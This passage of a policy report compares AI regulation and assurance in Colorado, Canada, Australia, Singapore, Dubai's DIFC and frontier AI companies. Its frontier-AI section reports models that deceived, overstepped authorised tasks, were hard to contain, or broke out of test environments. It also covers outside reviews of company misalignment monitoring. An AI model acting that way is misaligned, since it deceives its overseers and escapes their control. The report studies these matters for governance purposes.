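| Notice that the company uses AI | Before the decision | Before the decision, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | The main reasons, how the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | A description of the decision and the AI's role within 30 days, with more about the tool and data on request |
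| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |

Most of the consumer rights in the new act already existed in the 2024 act, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "enhanced". Rejected applicants lose their express entitlement to the main reasons for the decision. The attorney general's rules could restore part of this entitlement by specifying what the explanation must contain.

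The 2026 act improves on the 2024 act in some respects. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the training and authority to carry it out, considers the primary evidence and does not simply default to the AI's output. For the hiring tool, that means somebody reads the rejected applicant's CV and can reverse the decision. The 2026 act also protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there, whereas the 2024 act covered only residents.

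Human review helps only applicants who ask for it, one case at a time. Suppose the tool rejects 400 women who have taken career breaks, and 10 of them request a review. A good reviewer may reverse all 10 rejections, but the other 390 women stay rejected and nobody has to look for the pattern. The yearly review in the 2024 act was meant to find such patterns, though it relied on employers to look honestly.

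The new act still gives companies another reason to test their tools. In discrimination cases under existing state law, courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its share. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing, argues that companies may therefore adopt the testing and governance that lawmakers removed from the statute, to prove they took care. This is plausible for a large vendor with many customers. But the incentive depends on the threat of a lawsuit, and an applicant without test results may struggle to show that a tool discriminates. A cautious lawyer could also advise against creating a record that might help the other side. Some New York employers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about publishing their audits.

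Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act covers hiring, lending, housing and insurance across the state, but lawmakers gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 to carry it out in the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

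### From "high-risk" to "materially influences"

The 2026 act drops the label "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law therefore covers a hiring tool that scores applicants. It excludes clerical uses, such as software that only summarises CVs for a recruiter.

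The law firms disagree about whether this test is easier to meet than the old one. Goodwin thinks the threshold may be lower, because "non-de minimis" sounds like less than "substantial". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new scope significantly narrower. The 2024 act's definition supports the second view on this point. Under that definition, a "substantial factor" only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, whereas the new act requires the output to actually affect the outcome. If a recruiter reads a tool's score and can show that it made no difference, the employer has a better argument under the new act than under the old one.

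Other changes widen the law. A technology no longer has to count as AI to be covered, so the law can apply to a simple scoring formula that processes personal data. Goodwin also notes that banks no longer get special treatment. The firm's claim that the law now reaches further into healthcare is less convincing, because most of the act doesn't apply to organisations under the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about jobs. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the law for exempting many likely users of the technology.

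Colorado's test still covers far more than New York's or California's. A score that carries 35 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision can fall outside New York's audit law, but it would almost certainly count as a material influence in Colorado. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, which start on the same day as Colorado's, apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, and that they leave out many smaller businesses. Colorado does not exempt businesses because of their size.

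The definition is also unsettled. The Colorado Attorney General published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, notes that the draft contains detailed standards for material influence and human review. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrower approach to material influence and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In written comments submitted on the day of the hearing, EPIC and two other groups complained that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility.

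### The voluntary replacements in Canada and Australia

Canada published a voluntary code in September 2023, while its bill was still in committee, to cover the period before the law would take effect. Companies that sign it commit to measures on accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Developers of systems open to the public also agree to have third parties audit those systems before release, which is more than the bill would have required of most companies.

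The code covers only advanced generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. It does not cover an ordinary hiring tool that scores CVs, although hiring was the first class of use listed in the bill. The code was meant as a stopgap, but when the bill lapsed it became the main federal instrument written for private companies' AI. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits, and would not bring back the old bill in full.

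In September 2024, Australia published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard and its proposal for compulsory rules on the same day. The first nine guardrails were the same in both, so that companies could prepare early. The tenth was a conformity assessment in the proposed rules, but consultation with the people affected by a company's systems in the voluntary standard. A company could therefore follow the whole voluntary standard without showing anyone that it had.

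In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre condensed the standard into guidance with six practices. The National AI Plan, released in December, did not take the compulsory guardrails forward. It relies on existing laws to deal with harm from AI, with each regulator responsible for its own sector. It also committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute that would test advanced systems and advise on gaps in the law. The institute can supply expertise that regulators lack, but it does not check hiring tools before employers use them.

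### Were the rules rightly dropped?

One explanation is that lawmakers corrected their own mistakes. Canada's 2022 bill is the best evidence for this, because it attached large fines to a category it did not define. In Colorado, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him as calling the first "pretty aggressive". "Reasonable care" is also a demanding standard for a small employer that buys its hiring tool from a vendor and cannot examine how it works.

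The other explanation is that lobbying and federal pressure removed the protections before anyone had tried them. EPIC points out that Polis supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's repealed act.

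Vagueness and cost explain only part of what Colorado removed. The impact assessment was among the clearest parts of the 2024 act, which listed what it had to contain and accepted similar assessments that companies had done for other laws. Lawmakers could have replaced the duty of care and kept the assessment, perhaps with an exemption for small deployers. Complaints about vagueness have also continued despite the replacement, including a dispute over the phrase "materially influences".

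Pressure doesn't fully explain the withdrawals either. In Colorado, legislators who had supported the first act joined the near-unanimous votes, and the governor, who had disliked the act from the beginning, had tried to change it before xAI sued. In Canada the immediate cause was a political crisis unrelated to AI. Lobbying is a more plausible explanation in Australia, where the government adopted the position that business groups had urged, but independent advice had also supported that position.

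The evidence suggests that these governments were right to reconsider the broadest duties but gave up the assessments too easily. The EU faced similar complaints but has so far postponed its high-risk duties rather than withdrawing them. None of the three governments first tried a limited version, such as compulsory assessments for hiring alone, which would have shown how much assessments cost and how often they find a fault. Every January from 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to lawmakers on how many enforcement actions the office brings and how many companies get time to correct violations. The report does not have to cover how often the tools discriminate, which companies are no longer required to assess.

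## Singapore and Dubai: government self-assessment tools and the turn to outside assessors

Singapore and Dubai both began by offering companies free tools to assess their own AI, and later turned to outside assessors. In Singapore, self-assessment and outside assessment are both still voluntary. Dubai has a compulsory scheme, but only within the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own commercial laws and data protection regulator. Companies there need a certificate before they use AI for certain high-risk processing of personal data. The regulator began enforcing this rule in January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's requirements for high-risk systems are due to apply.

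### What a company does with AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its privacy regulator launched AI Verify in May 2022. It combines a framework, which lists what a responsible company should do, with software for testing models. A non-profit subsidiary of IMDA runs it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, companies such as Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines advised on its development, and a May 2025 update extended it to generative AI.

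The framework has 106 checks under 11 principles. Safety has the most, with 17, while fairness has six and explainability one. Each check pairs a process with evidence that the company followed it. Under transparency, for instance, the maker of a hiring tool should have a policy on how it tells people about the tool's purpose and limits, and the evidence is the policy document. This improves on the EU expert group's checklist because a buyer can ask to see the document. But the document proves only that the company has a policy, and applicants may still never learn that software scored them.

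The software also tests conventional models, such as those that classify applicants, for fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation describes these as black-box tests, which assess a model by its outputs rather than its inner workings. The company supplies the model and the test data, and chooses the measure of fairness using a decision tree explained in the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*.

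The choice of measure can determine the result. Suppose the hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, and that everyone it selects is qualified. If 50 of the men and 35 of the women were qualified, the results are:

| Measure | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

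Both measures are defensible. The second takes qualifications into account, but it relies on somebody's judgement of who is qualified, and that judgement may be biased. A company that tried both could report only the more flattering result.

The company then combines its test results and completed checklist into a standard summary report, which it can share with customers and regulators or keep private. The report describes how closely the company's practices match the framework. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that AI Verify gives no pass or fail grades. The report is not a certificate, because the company produces it about its own system. An outside auditor can use the same framework to check a client's work, but no rule requires a company to hire one.

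### Singapore's trial of outside testing

In February 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that 17 organisations and 16 testing firms took part. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. The organisation that built or deployed an application could not act as its tester. The tester had to test the whole application, not just its language model, and run technical tests instead of reviewing paperwork.

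Most of the organisations worried chiefly about accuracy, followed by compliance with the rules of their own industry and harmful content. The tests varied with the application:

| Application | Tester | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Fairly | Impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Softserve | Whether the AI extracted the right facts and recommended the right follow-up |
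| Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Harmful content, invented answers, and refusals to answer legitimate questions |
| Standard Chartered's draft emails to wealthy clients | PwC | False or contradictory statements, and consistency between drafts |

The job-screening test used the same ratios as New York's compulsory audits. The hospital test was more thorough than most. Softserve compared the facts the AI extracted with a medical expert's version, then put those facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should be. This can show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines. A general score for summary quality could miss either fault. For example, a colonoscopy summary can be useless even if its only error is the number of polyps.

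Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. The hospital's historical records had to be relabelled before Softserve could use them. Confidentiality or security rules were an obstacle in five cases. Testing typically took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases.

That is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If an application fails once in 100 cases, 300 randomly chosen cases have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is 3 per cent. In an essay published with the results, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates that catching such a rare failure with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The correct figure is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would have only a 63 per cent chance of including a failure.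 The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point that testers should deliberately generate unusual cases instead of relying on a large number of prompts.

Grading the answers was another problem. Fourteen testers used a language model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers. Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge from the same family as the model being tested might be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. Most testers had people check a sample of the grades. The reliability of an outside test therefore depends on this human check, which a buyer is unlikely to see.

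The participants asked for a framework to accredit testing. The organisers had already listed a possible accreditation programme among their aims, but it did not yet exist in 2025. IMDA first drafted a starter kit on testing and put it out for consultation. This order makes sense because an accreditor needs agreed testing methods to judge a firm against. Ten of the testers used proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about how they worked.

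### Dubai's ethics tool and Regulation 10

Dubai's first tool was closer to the EU checklist than to AI Verify. In January 2019 Smart Dubai, the city's digital government agency, published AI ethics guidelines and an online self-assessment tool. Organisations that develop or operate an AI system use the tool to rate the system against the guidelines, which cover fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. Using the tool is voluntary, and organisations judge their own answers.

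The DIFC added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules in September 2023. The regulation covers AI that processes personal data with some autonomy. The text published by DIFC places the main responsibility on the deployer, a term that includes anyone who benefits from the system's output. A bank in the centre that builds its own AI to screen loan applications is therefore a deployer, whereas such a bank's status under South Korea's Act is open to dispute.

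Companies must tell users how the AI uses their data and which codes or certifications its designers followed, such as the guidelines of the Dubai Digital Authority, which took over Smart Dubai's work. Anyone the system affects can also ask for evidence that it meets the certification requirements, for an assessment of the risk of unjust bias, and for proof that it calls in a person when a result may be discriminatory. The company may remove trade secrets from its reply, but the regulator can demand the full version. On paper, this gives a rejected job applicant much more information than New York's published ratios or an entry in the EU's database.

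### Which processing needs a certificate

A company may use AI commercially for the high-risk processing that Regulation 10 singles out only if four conditions hold:

1. The regulator has set audit and certification requirements for such systems.
2. The system meets them.
3. The system processes personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved.
4. The deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose role resembles that of a data protection officer.

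Under the first condition, nobody may use AI for this processing until the requirements exist. The EU, by contrast, postponed the duties when its standards were late. The DIFC's approach is stricter in principle, but it was not enforced at first. The regulation took effect in 2023, and the DIFC published its certification framework in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but enforcement did not begin until 2026. On a strict reading, companies that used such AI in the meantime were breaking the rule. The scheme may still have been incomplete in 2026. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (January 2026) describes general certification requirements, and stricter ones for high-risk processing, as expected later that year.

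It is also unclear how much processing the certification rule covers. Malik (2026), in *DIFC Regulation 10*, a guide from the compliance software company Vanta, lists the four kinds of high-risk processing in DIFC law:

- processing with new or different technology that materially increases the risk to people's rights or makes those rights harder to exercise
- processing of large amounts of personal data where a high risk is likely
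- systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects
- processing of a material amount of sensitive data, such as health or biometric data

Malik's guide describes the duty to certify without distinguishing between the four, but the 2023 text of the regulation attaches that duty only to the first. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) gives the same trigger. A newly bought hiring tool would probably qualify as new technology that increases risk. But a bank that has scored borrowers with the same software for ten years could argue that its method is not new, however seriously a low score affects people. The narrow reading fits the text better, although it makes the age of the technology matter more than the harm it can do. Under either reading, the company first judges whether it needs a certificate,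 so even compulsory certification starts with self-assessment.

### Who certifies, and against what

Only a DIFC-accredited body can issue the certificate, which covers one system and not the whole company. The DIFC says that an advisory committee of outside experts helped design the process, in an account published by the Global Privacy Assembly (2024), an association of privacy regulators. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary of the framework, reports that certifiers must show independence and expertise and have procedures for handling complaints.

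The DIFC has few external certifiers. In November 2025, five weeks before enforcement began, Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025) described White Label Consultancy, a privacy consultancy, as the only one. By September 2026, Malik had named another, Middle East Privacy. That firm also supplies outsourced Autonomous Systems Officers, who oversee a client's AI. If it supplied the officer and certified the system for the same client, it would be judging its own work. Malik does not suggest that it has done this. It is unclear whether the DIFC bans certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify, as ISO/IEC 42006 does.

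The regulation requires systems to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, adds that companies seeking a certificate must set up an internal governance framework and take other organisational and technical measures. Under the regulation, a fair system treats people equally regardless of characteristics such as race and gender, and avoids bias or reduces it where possible. Like the EU's AI Act, the regulation sets no numerical threshold for fairness, so each certifier has to decide for itself whether a hiring tool is fair.

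In June 2026 the DIFC proposed adding safety to these principles and letting the regulator recognise outside certification schemes. Hadef & Partners, a law firm, thinks this could spare companies from certifying the same system twice. The benefit to the public depends on which schemes the regulator recognises. If it accepted ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate covering how a company manages AI could replace one covering the system that makes decisions about people. The consultation closed on 18 July, and the changes were not yet law in August, according to Noqta.

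Dubai also has a voluntary certificate for AI companies, the Dubai AI Seal, which applies across the city and does not involve examining individual systems. The Dubai Media Office counted 325 applicants by May 2025, whereas Malta's voluntary scheme had none in its first year. Five months later, the city's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to companies with the seal, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*. A vendor that sells mainly to the government may now have little choice but to apply.

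### Building a market or starting with a duty

Singapore is trying to develop a market for AI testing before any law requires it. Testing firms gain experience on real applications, and the government learns what a reasonable test involves. This avoids the EU's problems of late standards and too few assessors. But only willing companies take part, and a company that suspects its hiring tool is biased has little reason to volunteer.

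The DIFC placed its duty under a regulator that already had enforcement powers. The regulator's office dates from 2007, according to DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection*, and can already fine companies under the data protection law. Since July 2025, people harmed by a company's breach of the data protection rules can also claim compensation, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*. By contrast, Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. The DIFC's regulator may be less independent than its powers suggest, because the commissioner, Jacques Visser, is also chief legal officer of the authority that runs the centre and has an interest in attracting companies to it.

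No evidence yet shows that either approach has made AI systems safer or fairer. No DIFC certificate appears to have been publicly reported, so it is unclear whether any system has passed or failed. Singapore's pilot showed that outside testers can examine a working application within a few weeks. But its organisers chose not to see the test results, so they cannot say how many applications had serious faults or how many of those faults were fixed. Future pilots could collect both figures anonymously, and the DIFC could publish a register of certified systems so that an applicant rejected by an AI system could check whether it was certified.

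## Frontier AI companies: from voluntary safety commitments to government review before release

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly decided for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The dangers include help with making weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act against their developers' wishes. In 2023 and 2024, the companies made joint promises to governments and wrote their own safety rules. California, New York and the EU have since made parts of those rules compulsory, and in June 2026 the US government began to intervene directly in releases.

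### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
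3. protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do safely
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. apply AI to large problems such as cancer and climate change

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept these promises. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could keep its promises without changing the products it already sold.

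At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set its own level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

### How a company's framework works

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. They have four main parts, which Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons illustrate:

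1. A capability threshold: the company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to a would-be attacker with modest resources and expertise.
2. A test: the company examines whether a new model has that ability.
3. A required safeguard: if it does, the company must add protections, such as classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones) and tighter security for the weights.
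4. A decision: the company judges whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then releases the model or holds it back.

Every step is self-assessment, though a company may invite outsiders to help with the tests. Anthropic activated this set of safeguards in May 2025.

The test has proved harder than the companies expected. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining a later version of its policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company sensibly applied the safeguards as a precaution, but another company with the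 same results could have decided that its model was below the threshold.

A safeguard can also fail without anybody outside the company noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the fault, but the public learned of it only because the company chose to publish it.

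### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For model weights, the indicators were whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator.

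| Group or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All sixteen companies | 53% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association | 74% |
| The other ten companies | 41% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the weakest area, but they may have protected their weights without publishing evidence of it. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was possible. The best score overstates the companies' efforts, because many earned it by not offering systems that generate sound or images.

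The wording of the promises made scoring difficult. One promise is to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the White House never specified what that required. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The scores also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they did about each one.

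### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before companies promised in Seoul not to build models they could not make safe, Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

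Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that redefining the strongest safeguards to make them easy to meet would defeat their purpose.

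Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a list of what it will do whatever its rivals do, and a separate list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but calls them nonbinding. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders must review in certain circumstances.

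*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, later listed the change among the ways Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model.

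Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But it had rivals in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic also needed nobody's permission to withdraw the pledge. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Each revision may have good scientific reasons, but outsiders still have to compare a model with thresholds that the company being assessed can change.

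### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is the best recent evidence that self-assessment can stop a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October. The tests assessed alignment, which is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost a product launch in a competitive market, and no law had required it to run those tests. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

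The critics are concerned about models that a company holds back. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought training should stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Not selling a model protects customers, but it does less to stop the model from escaping its restrictions while the company's own staff are using it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

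GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, only weeks later. OpenAI may have fixed the problems by then, but it set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the new model passed.

### An outsider reviews Anthropic's self-assessment

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has examined several of Anthropic's self-assessments. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages and covers models up to July 2026. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The report includes Claude's review of this assessment, and Claude is the family of models that the report assesses.

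In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

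The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because if the risk is low due to the models' limited ability, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. A reader of the public report might take the "low" rating as evidence that the safeguards work.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who conducted METR's review, call it "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the report's argument without testing a model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments.

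Their verdict fits a pattern. In each of three reviews during 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating and objected to the case for it:

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| May | Very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | The report's evidence was inadequate to establish it |
| October | Low risk from misalignment | The evidence could not confidently rule misalignment out |
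| November | Low risk from models automating AI research | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The May review shows that a careful outsider can catch flaws in a company's own report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". If it had seen only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

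In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper, drawing on extensive private data, and METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Its private central estimate was a factor just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but the private one would have shown readers more clearly how close Anthropic was to a doubling, which it treated as significant.

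Few outsiders can check METR's own conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show rivals how to move faster. That worry is reasonable for a company and arguably for the public, since faster progress at other laboratories could add to the risk. A government inspector could read the same material without publishing it.

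In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with people from AI laboratories. Above all, Gyges argues, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's willingness to publish awkward findings counts against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise a risk report but cannot delay a model's release.

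### Promises that became duties

Company frameworks gave lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic and GovAI both credit them with shaping California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These rules define the most powerful models partly by the computation used to train them, and ask their developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
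|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 | A voluntary way to meet compulsory duties in the AI Act |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the Commission |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
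| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a fine, and can also act against materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company still writes the framework, picks the thresholds and runs the tests. It may weaken the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February change without breaking this rule.

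SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The EU code expects companies that sign it to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. None of the three requires a certificate before release.

Making voluntary commitments legally binding can also lead companies to commit to less. Anthropic complies with these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the company's voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. He also says Anthropic was the first to create such an alternative. Amodei defends this arrangement, too, on grounds of flexibility. A sensible lawyer would want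 an enforceable document to be short, which is a reason for lawmakers to specify what a framework must contain instead of simply enforcing whatever companies write.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that proposed federal rules overriding much state law on the subject. The draft was stronger in some respects than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI instead wants Congress to require incident reports, create powers to investigate serious incidents and make companies' internal use of models more visible. After AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

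### The US "voluntary framework" and the order of 12 June

President Trump's administration came to office opposed to regulating AI. In early June 2026 it issued an executive order that provided for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

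The government instead relied on its powers over exports, which the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after Anthropic launched them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from the market and could not restore them until 1 July.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the restriction the best route to a wider release, but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

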